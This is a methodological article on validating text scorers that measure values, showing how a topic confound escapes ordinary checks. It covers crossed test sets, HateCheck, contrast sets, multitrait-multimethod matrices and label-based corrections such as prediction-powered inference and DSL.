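To count supporting and opposing documents separately, an auditor needs a scorer that can distinguish them. The usual ways of validating a scorer don't test whether it can.

### Why ordinary validation misses the topic confound

Consider an invented scorer that responds strongly to topic and weakly to stance:

score = 0.8R + 0.1T + noise

The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. Texts that endorse the value have R = 1 and T = +1, so they score 0.9 on average. The AUC for separating them from another group is Φ(d / (0.2 × √2)), where d is the difference between the two groups' average scores and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

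| Endorsing texts compared with | Average score of those texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated texts | 0 | above 0.99 |
| Opposing texts | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| Neutral reports | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Most researchers would run only the first comparison, because they draw negative examples at random and most texts are unrelated to any given value. If 98% of the negatives are unrelated, 1% oppose the value and 1% report on it neutrally, the overall AUC is still 0.99. Removing T from the formula would lower the AUC against unrelated texts only from 0.999 to 0.998, so this test can hardly detect whether the scorer responds to stance.

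Another common check is to show reviewers a text with its label and ask whether the label fits. Reviewers can accept "tradition" as the label for a complaint about tradition because it matches the topic. The 98.8% acceptance rate for the values extracted from Claude's conversations has this weakness. Reviewers should say which side the writer takes before they see the label.

Agreement with a second scorer doesn't reveal a fault that both share. Suppose half the texts in a sample are unrelated to the value and the rest are split evenly between support, opposition and neutrality. Two scorers that follow the formula, with independent noise, would correlate at 0.80, and they would still do so if neither responded to stance at all.

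*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had language models from seven providers score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 constructs, and it treats higher agreement between the models as stronger evidence of validity. It also compares each model with an older measure that doesn't use language models. This comparison is useful as long as the older measure doesn't just count topic words.

### Building a crossed test set

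A better test includes every combination of topic and stance, so that neither predicts the other. A researcher could build one for the value of tradition in six steps.

1. **Cross topic with stance.** Write supporting, neutral and opposing sentences about a custom, then write the same sentences about something unrelated to tradition.
2. **Add negation and mention.** Put "not" into supporting sentences as well as opposing ones, so that a scorer can't pass by treating "not" as rejection. Quote people the writer disagrees with on both sides.
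3. **Write minimal pairs.** Change as few words as possible between a sentence and its opposite.
4. **Include endorsements without value words.** Some writers show that they keep a custom without naming it.
5. **Hold out whole topics.** If the researcher adjusts a prompt or threshold on sentences about processions, the final test should use weddings, dress or mourning. Each topic needs equal numbers of supporting and opposing sentences, and a target-blind baseline can reveal any remaining shortcut.
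6. **Have people check each cell.** Readers who didn't write the sentences should say what each one is about, which side the writer takes and whether a real person might write it.

The table shows one topic.

| Form | Supports tradition | Neutral | Opposes tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "The village should keep its harvest procession." | "The village will discuss its harvest procession." | "The village should scrap its harvest procession." |
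| Negated | "The village should not scrap its harvest procession." | "The village did not discuss its harvest procession." | "The village should not keep its harvest procession." |
| Quoted | "'Scrap the procession,' said the mayor, and she was wrong." | "'Scrap the procession,' said the mayor on Monday." | "'Keep the procession,' said the mayor, and she was wrong." |
| Custom not named | "Every September I walk behind the wheat cart, as my father did." | "The wheat cart leaves the square at ten." | "My father made me walk behind the wheat cart, and I won't do that to my son." |

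Replacing the procession with a recycling depot in the first three rows adds nine cells, for a total of 21. A good scorer for tradition should give all nine a zero, including "The village should keep its recycling depot." The last row has no depot version because "as my father did" would make even a weekly trip to the depot sound like a family custom.

The words "keep" and "scrap" each appear in both supporting and opposing sentences. The first three rows contain six of these sentences, and a scorer that counts "keep" as support and "scrap" as opposition will get four of them wrong.

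### What to report and how many items to write

The most basic result is the error rate in each cell. If the invented scorer counts every text scoring above 0.45 as endorsement, it wrongly flags 1% of unrelated texts, 89% of opposing texts and 96% of neutral reports, and it misses 1% of endorsements. In a collection where 97% of texts are unrelated and the other three groups make up 1% each, its overall accuracy would still be 97%.

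For scorers that output a number, two averages over minimal pairs are more informative:

stance shift = average of (supporting text − its opposing twin)

topic shift = average of (neutral text about the value − its unrelated twin)

A scorer that measured R × T perfectly would have a stance shift of 2 and a topic shift of 0. The invented scorer has a stance shift of 0.2 and a topic shift of 0.8. Because scorers use different scales, it is easier to compare their ratios of topic shift to stance shift. The invented scorer's ratio is 4, and it should be 0. The topic shift has to come from neutral texts, since a good scorer should give a supportive text about tradition a higher score than a supportive text about recycling.

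The number of items depends on the precision needed. To estimate an error rate p to within d in either direction, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

items per cell. With an error rate near 50%, this is 96 items for a margin of 10 percentage points and about 385 for 5 points. With an error rate near 10%, 138 items are enough for 5 points. A test with 96 items in each of the 21 cells would have 2,016 sentences.

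Using minimal pairs reduces the number of items a test needs. Suppose a researcher wants to measure the invented scorer's stance shift to within 0.05. If the noise in the two halves of a pair is independent, this takes 123 pairs. But the scorer probably makes similar errors on two sentences that share most of their words. If the noise correlates at 0.8 within pairs, 25 pairs are enough.

These numbers are valid only if the items are independent, and sentences made from one template are not. If a researcher puts seven customs into the same sentence and the scorer fails on all seven, that is closer to one failure than to seven. In *LUCID* (2026), which analyzes labeled steps of mathematical reasoning, for example, standard errors tripled when the analysis allowed for several steps coming from the same problem.

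### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a test of this kind for hate-speech detectors. They chose 29 abilities to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of 16 organizations, most of which monitor and report online hate. Eighteen of the tests contain different expressions of hate, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, usually with only small differences.

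The team made most of the sentences by putting the names of seven groups into templates. Five of ten trained annotators checked each sentence, and they almost always agreed (a kappa of 0.93). If fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, the team dropped the sentence and all others from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences.

They tested two BERT classifiers, trained on different collections of tweets, and two commercial products. The table shows the percentage of sentences each one labeled correctly.

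| Test | Correct label | BERT 1 | BERT 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike, such as "I hate [group]" | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Praise, such as "I love [group]" | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Neutral statement that names a group | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
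| Reply that quotes hate to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

The first two rows show a topic confound. BERT 1 flagged 89% of the statements of dislike but also 78% of the statements of praise, so it responded mostly to the name of the group. Yet both BERT classifiers had a macro-F1 of about 0.70 on ordinary test data, a score that does not show where they failed.

SiftNinja's results show why researchers have to read the cells together. It labeled nearly everything harmless, so it scored 96.2% on negated hate but missed 92% of the plainest hate.

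These detectors date from around 2020, and current language models do far better, but the test design is still useful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended it to ten languages and kept the tests for quoted hate. That version has 36,582 cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

Röttger and colleagues point out that such tests have only negative predictive power, meaning that a low score reveals a weakness, but a high score shows only that the scorer lacks that particular weakness. They left out humor because the people they interviewed disagreed about when a joke is hateful. Dropping every disputed sentence from a value test would likewise leave satire mostly untested, though scorers may do worst there.

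### Contrast sets

Template sentences are tidier than real writing. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead had experts make small edits to items from existing test sets, usually changing the correct label. The experts worked without looking at any model's output, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's mistakes.

One of their ten datasets, PERSPECTRUM, pairs claims with arguments, and the task is to decide whether each argument supports or opposes its claim. The argument that school uniforms emphasize social divisions opposes the claim that pupils should wear uniforms but supports the claim that schools should ban them. In the film-review dataset, IMDb, the experts rewrote negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa.

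| | PERSPECTRUM | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Model, original items | 90.3% | 93.8% |
| Model, edited items | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Model, original and edited version both right | 78.8% | 77.8% |
| People, original items | 91.5% | 94.3% |
| People, edited items | 90.3% | 93.9% |

People did almost as well on the edited items, so the edits hadn't simply made the task harder. The model's drop on IMDb is clear, but chance could explain much of its 4.6-point drop on PERSPECTRUM, where 217 edited items leave an uncertainty of about 5 points.

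The third row, which Gardner and colleagues call *contrast consistency*, is the most useful for detecting a topic confound. A scorer that ignores stance gives both versions the same label, so it gets exactly one right. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing, but its consistency is 0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

For most of the datasets, each edit took one to three minutes. At that rate, writing the 2,016 sentences of the crossed test would take roughly 34 to 101 hours, not counting checking. Researchers who measure values could also edit real posts, which would keep the spelling mistakes and changes of subject that scorers have to handle in practice.

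### Survey questions that vary concept and wording

In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) applied the same idea to embeddings. They wrote 5,436 survey questions on 117 concepts, using 19 templates. For example, a question about the state of health services has counterparts about medical services, a similar concept, and religious services, a different one. Each question also appears in other wordings, such as "Do you agree that the state of health services in your country is good?"

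This allows two comparisons. In the first, all questions have the same wording, and the question on the similar concept should be closer to the original than the question on the different concept. The second is harder because a reworded question on the same concept has to be closer to the original than an identically worded question on a different one. The table shows how often each model got the order right.

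| Embedding model | Similar concept closer, same wording | Same concept closer despite new wording |
|---|---|---|
| All-DistilRoBERTa | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| All-MPNet-base | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 95.4% | 87.2% |

The older models Fang and colleagues tested, including plain BERT, did not pass reliably. But on the second comparison, a simple method that counts words and gives rare ones more weight was right 94.5% of the time. They treat that figure with caution because the method's vocabulary came from the test questions.

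Neither comparison tests stance, so a model can pass both and still place a claim close to its opposite, as in Truong and colleagues' global warming example. A third comparison would keep the concept and most of the wording but reverse the claim, for example by changing "good" to "poor". It would then check whether the reversed question ends up further from the original than a reworded one does.

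Fang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recover properties of the questions from the embeddings, and compared the results with those from random embeddings. The classifiers trained on random embeddings still identified the type of wording 69% to 74% of the time, because a random but fixed code for each word is enough to tell which words a question contains. A researcher who trains a classifier to find stance in embeddings should include the same baseline and hold out some stance words from training, or the classifier may only learn to recognize particular words such as "keep" and "scrap".

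### Agreement between methods

Psychologists have long dealt with the problem of measures that agree for the wrong reason. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that two measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity) and that a measure should not correlate too highly with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). To check both, a researcher measures several traits with each of several methods and computes all the correlations. They list four requirements:

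- Two methods that measure the same trait should correlate clearly above zero.
- This correlation should be higher than those between different traits measured by different methods.
- It should also be higher than those between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should have a similar pattern of correlations with one another under every method.

One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, both by asking their classmates and with a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of the four traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but the ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The classmates were mostly expressing a general opinion of each child.

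The method can detect a topic confound if the researcher includes the right traits. The next table shows correlations with the embedding score for "supports tradition". The numbers are invented. Topic accounts for 45% of the variation in every score, stance for 5%, habits of the method (such as giving long texts high scores) for 30%, and random noise for 20%.

| Other score | Same embedding method | A judge |
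|---|---|---|
| Supports tradition | 0.80 (scored again) | 0.50 |
| Opposes tradition | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Supports security | 0.30 | 0.00 |

If the researcher had measured only support for tradition and support for security, the score would have passed the first three requirements, because the two methods agree on tradition at 0.50, which is higher than both correlations with security. But the row for opposition shows that support for tradition correlates with opposition to it at 0.70 within the embedding method, when the correlation should be negative or close to zero. With that row included, the score fails the third requirement and only narrowly passes the second. Most of the 0.50 comes from topic, and most of the 0.70 comes from topic and method together.

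The first requirement is therefore the least demanding. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied three of the four requirements to personality measures for chatbots that play assigned characters. Of 360 tests, 99% met the first requirement, 79% the second and 71% the third, and 68% met all three. Failures were concentrated in certain traits. Creative imagination met the third requirement in only 18% of its tests, while respectfulness met all three in every test.

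*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends the logic of the matrix but lists its weaknesses. Ordinary correlations mix real differences with measurement error, the original guidelines include no significance tests, and it is often unclear what counts as a trait and what counts as a method. Their version measures each trait with several items, estimates the correlations without the measurement error, and tests each requirement statistically. For values, this would mean scoring support for tradition with several prompts or sets of sentences per method.

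They also treat the line between trait and method as a choice that depends on the research question, as Campbell and Fiske did. For example, topic is a nuisance when measuring endorsement but the target when measuring relevance.

### Checking a scorer on real documents

Crossed tests show where a scorer fails, but not how often those cases occur in a given collection. Measuring that requires people to label real documents, and a purely random sample will contain few useful ones. If 1% of posts concern tradition and a third of those oppose it, 1,000 random posts will include about three that oppose it.

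The researcher therefore has to look for relevant documents on both sides, for example by sampling more heavily from religious and atheist forums. If the researcher chose them only with the scorer under test, the sample would leave out the documents the scorer misses and hide those mistakes. The researcher should still draw some of the sample from the remaining documents, and should record each document's chance of selection.

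Annotators need separate labels for support, opposition, neutral discussion, off-topic texts and cases where they can't tell. Without a neutral label, the test can't cover the texts that scorers most often misread.

Disagreement between annotators limits what any test can show. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each annotator labels 85% of texts correctly, making errors independently. Two annotators would agree on about 75% of texts, and even a perfect scorer would match each of them on only 85%. Researchers should report human agreement for each cell next to the scorer's errors.

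Experts can also judge texts without labelling them. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) asked six experts to arrange 20 statements at a time on a canvas, with similar ones close together. The researchers then checked how often an embedding model and an expert agreed on which of two statements was closer to a third. The models were 18 to 27 percentage points less reliable than the experts on Danish policy statements and 16 points less reliable on American government uses of AI. Models that ranked higher on this test also tended to rank higher at clustering the statements (a correlation of 0.86).

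The team worries that clusters can hide disagreement by grouping opposing views together. But their experts were free to decide what counts as similar, so they may have sorted by topic too. To test for stance, a researcher would have to ask the experts to sort by position.

The most convincing evidence comes from outside the texts, such as the survey answers that exposed the weakness of the embedding scores in the study of people debating a chatbot. The comparison needs some care, because relevance alone can predict a survey result, as it did for religiosity across US states. A researcher can separate relevance from endorsement by fitting

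survey answer = a + b × (average R) + c × (average R × T)

If c is clearly above zero, the stance scores carry information that the amount of discussion doesn't.

The work by Fang and colleagues shows why such tests also need a baseline. They used embeddings of survey questions and people's backgrounds to predict how 2,204 British respondents would answer questions left out of the training data. The best model's predictions correlated with the real answers at 0.41, compared with 0.19 for predicting each person's average answer. But random embeddings gave correlations of up to 0.34, so most of the improvement didn't depend on what the questions meant.

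For language models, the outside criterion can be behavior, such as whether an assistant planning a user's week protects the family holiday when work conflicts with it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings of behavior as its main criterion, because a language-model judge may share biases with the models it rates. It also estimates how reliable the human ratings are. Even a perfect measure can correlate with a criterion only up to the square root of the criterion's reliability, so a reliability of 0.64 limits the correlation to 0.8.

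### Correcting a corpus estimate with hand labels

If a scorer fails some of these tests, a researcher may still be able to use it to describe a whole corpus. The correction requires people to label a random sample that the scorer has also labeled. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

corrected average = (average of f over N documents) − (average of f − Y over n documents)

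Here f is the classifier's label and Y is the human label. The classifier labels all the documents, but people label only the n documents in the second part of the formula. That part estimates the classifier's average error, which the formula subtracts.

This repairs the example in which a classifier reversed the sign of a corpus's stance towards tradition. With neutral documents counted as 0, the true average stance of those 5,000 documents was −0.20, and the classifier reported +0.03. Suppose people label another 400 relevant documents drawn at random from the same corpus, and the sample happens to match the corpus exactly:

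| True stance | Documents | Classifier's mistakes | Total of f − Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 120 | 6 labeled oppose | −12 |
| Oppose | 200 | 40 labeled support | +80 |
| Neutral | 80 | 24 labeled support | +24 |

The average error is 92/400 = 0.23, and the corrected estimate is 0.03 − 0.23 = −0.20. Its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) / n + variance of f / N)

or ±0.07. A real sample would not match the corpus exactly, and the margin allows for that.

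The 400 human labels alone would also give −0.20, with a margin of ±0.09, so this classifier adds only a little precision. A classifier that made a quarter as many mistakes would reduce the margin to about ±0.04.

Multiplying f by a weight λ throughout the formula can also reduce a poor classifier's influence, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes. The estimate remains correct on average for any fixed λ. A weight of 0 leaves only the human labels, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. In the example, the best weight is about 0.62, which narrows the margin to ±0.06. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for calculating in advance how many labels are needed.

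*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced, lets the researcher label some kinds of documents more often than others. It replaces each document's label with

corrected label = g + (L / π) × (Y − g)

where g is a prediction based on the classifier's output and other information, L is 1 if a person labeled the document and 0 if not, and π is the document's chance of being chosen for labeling. The program makes each prediction with a model trained on other documents, so that it can't simply memorize the human label.

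Suppose ten similar documents all oppose tradition, so their correct label is −1, but the model predicts +1 for each. Each document has a one in ten chance of being selected for labeling by a person, and one is selected. Its corrected label is 1 + 10 × (−1 − 1) = −19, and the other nine keep +1. A label of −19 makes no sense for a single document, but the average of the ten is −1, which is right. The method corrects averages and regressions but leaves individual labels as unreliable as before.

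Egami and colleagues show that uncorrected labels can be badly misleading. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real misinformation dataset, a language model's labels were 78% accurate, and the share of misinformation estimated directly from them was off by 9 percentage points. With 100 human labels, DSL removed almost all of this bias, and its intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 points using the human labels alone.

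More complicated analyses require more labels. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on regressions with five parameters and found both unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. DSL was usually the more accurate, but on one of four datasets it did worse than the expert labels alone, and the team couldn't find out why. In *LUCID*'s regressions, DSL cut the typical error more than sevenfold with 200 expert labels, but had no advantage with around 1,200.

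Neither method needs any assumption about how the classifier errs, so both are well suited to a topic confound. But both require every document to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If an auditor samples only from documents that a relevance filter has flagged, posts like the one about the Friday candles can't be selected, and the correction holds only for the flagged documents. The labeled sample must also come from the corpus being measured, so labels from Reddit can't correct an estimate for news articles.

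The human labels must also be right. If annotators count neutral reports as support, the correction will move the estimate towards their mistake. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, offer a partial remedy. Two annotators label a random sample, and an expert labels a random part of it, including some texts on which the annotators agreed. The expert's labels are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the classifier's. In their experiments, when the annotators' labels were informative, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert's labels alone. They define the correct label as the one the expert procedure would produce, so the result would still be wrong if the written instructions confused discussing a value with supporting it.

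*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements instead of using trusted labels. Any such method has to assume something about how the measurements' errors are related. That assumption is risky when measuring values, because word lists, embeddings and loosely prompted judges can all misclassify the same complaint about tradition as support for it.
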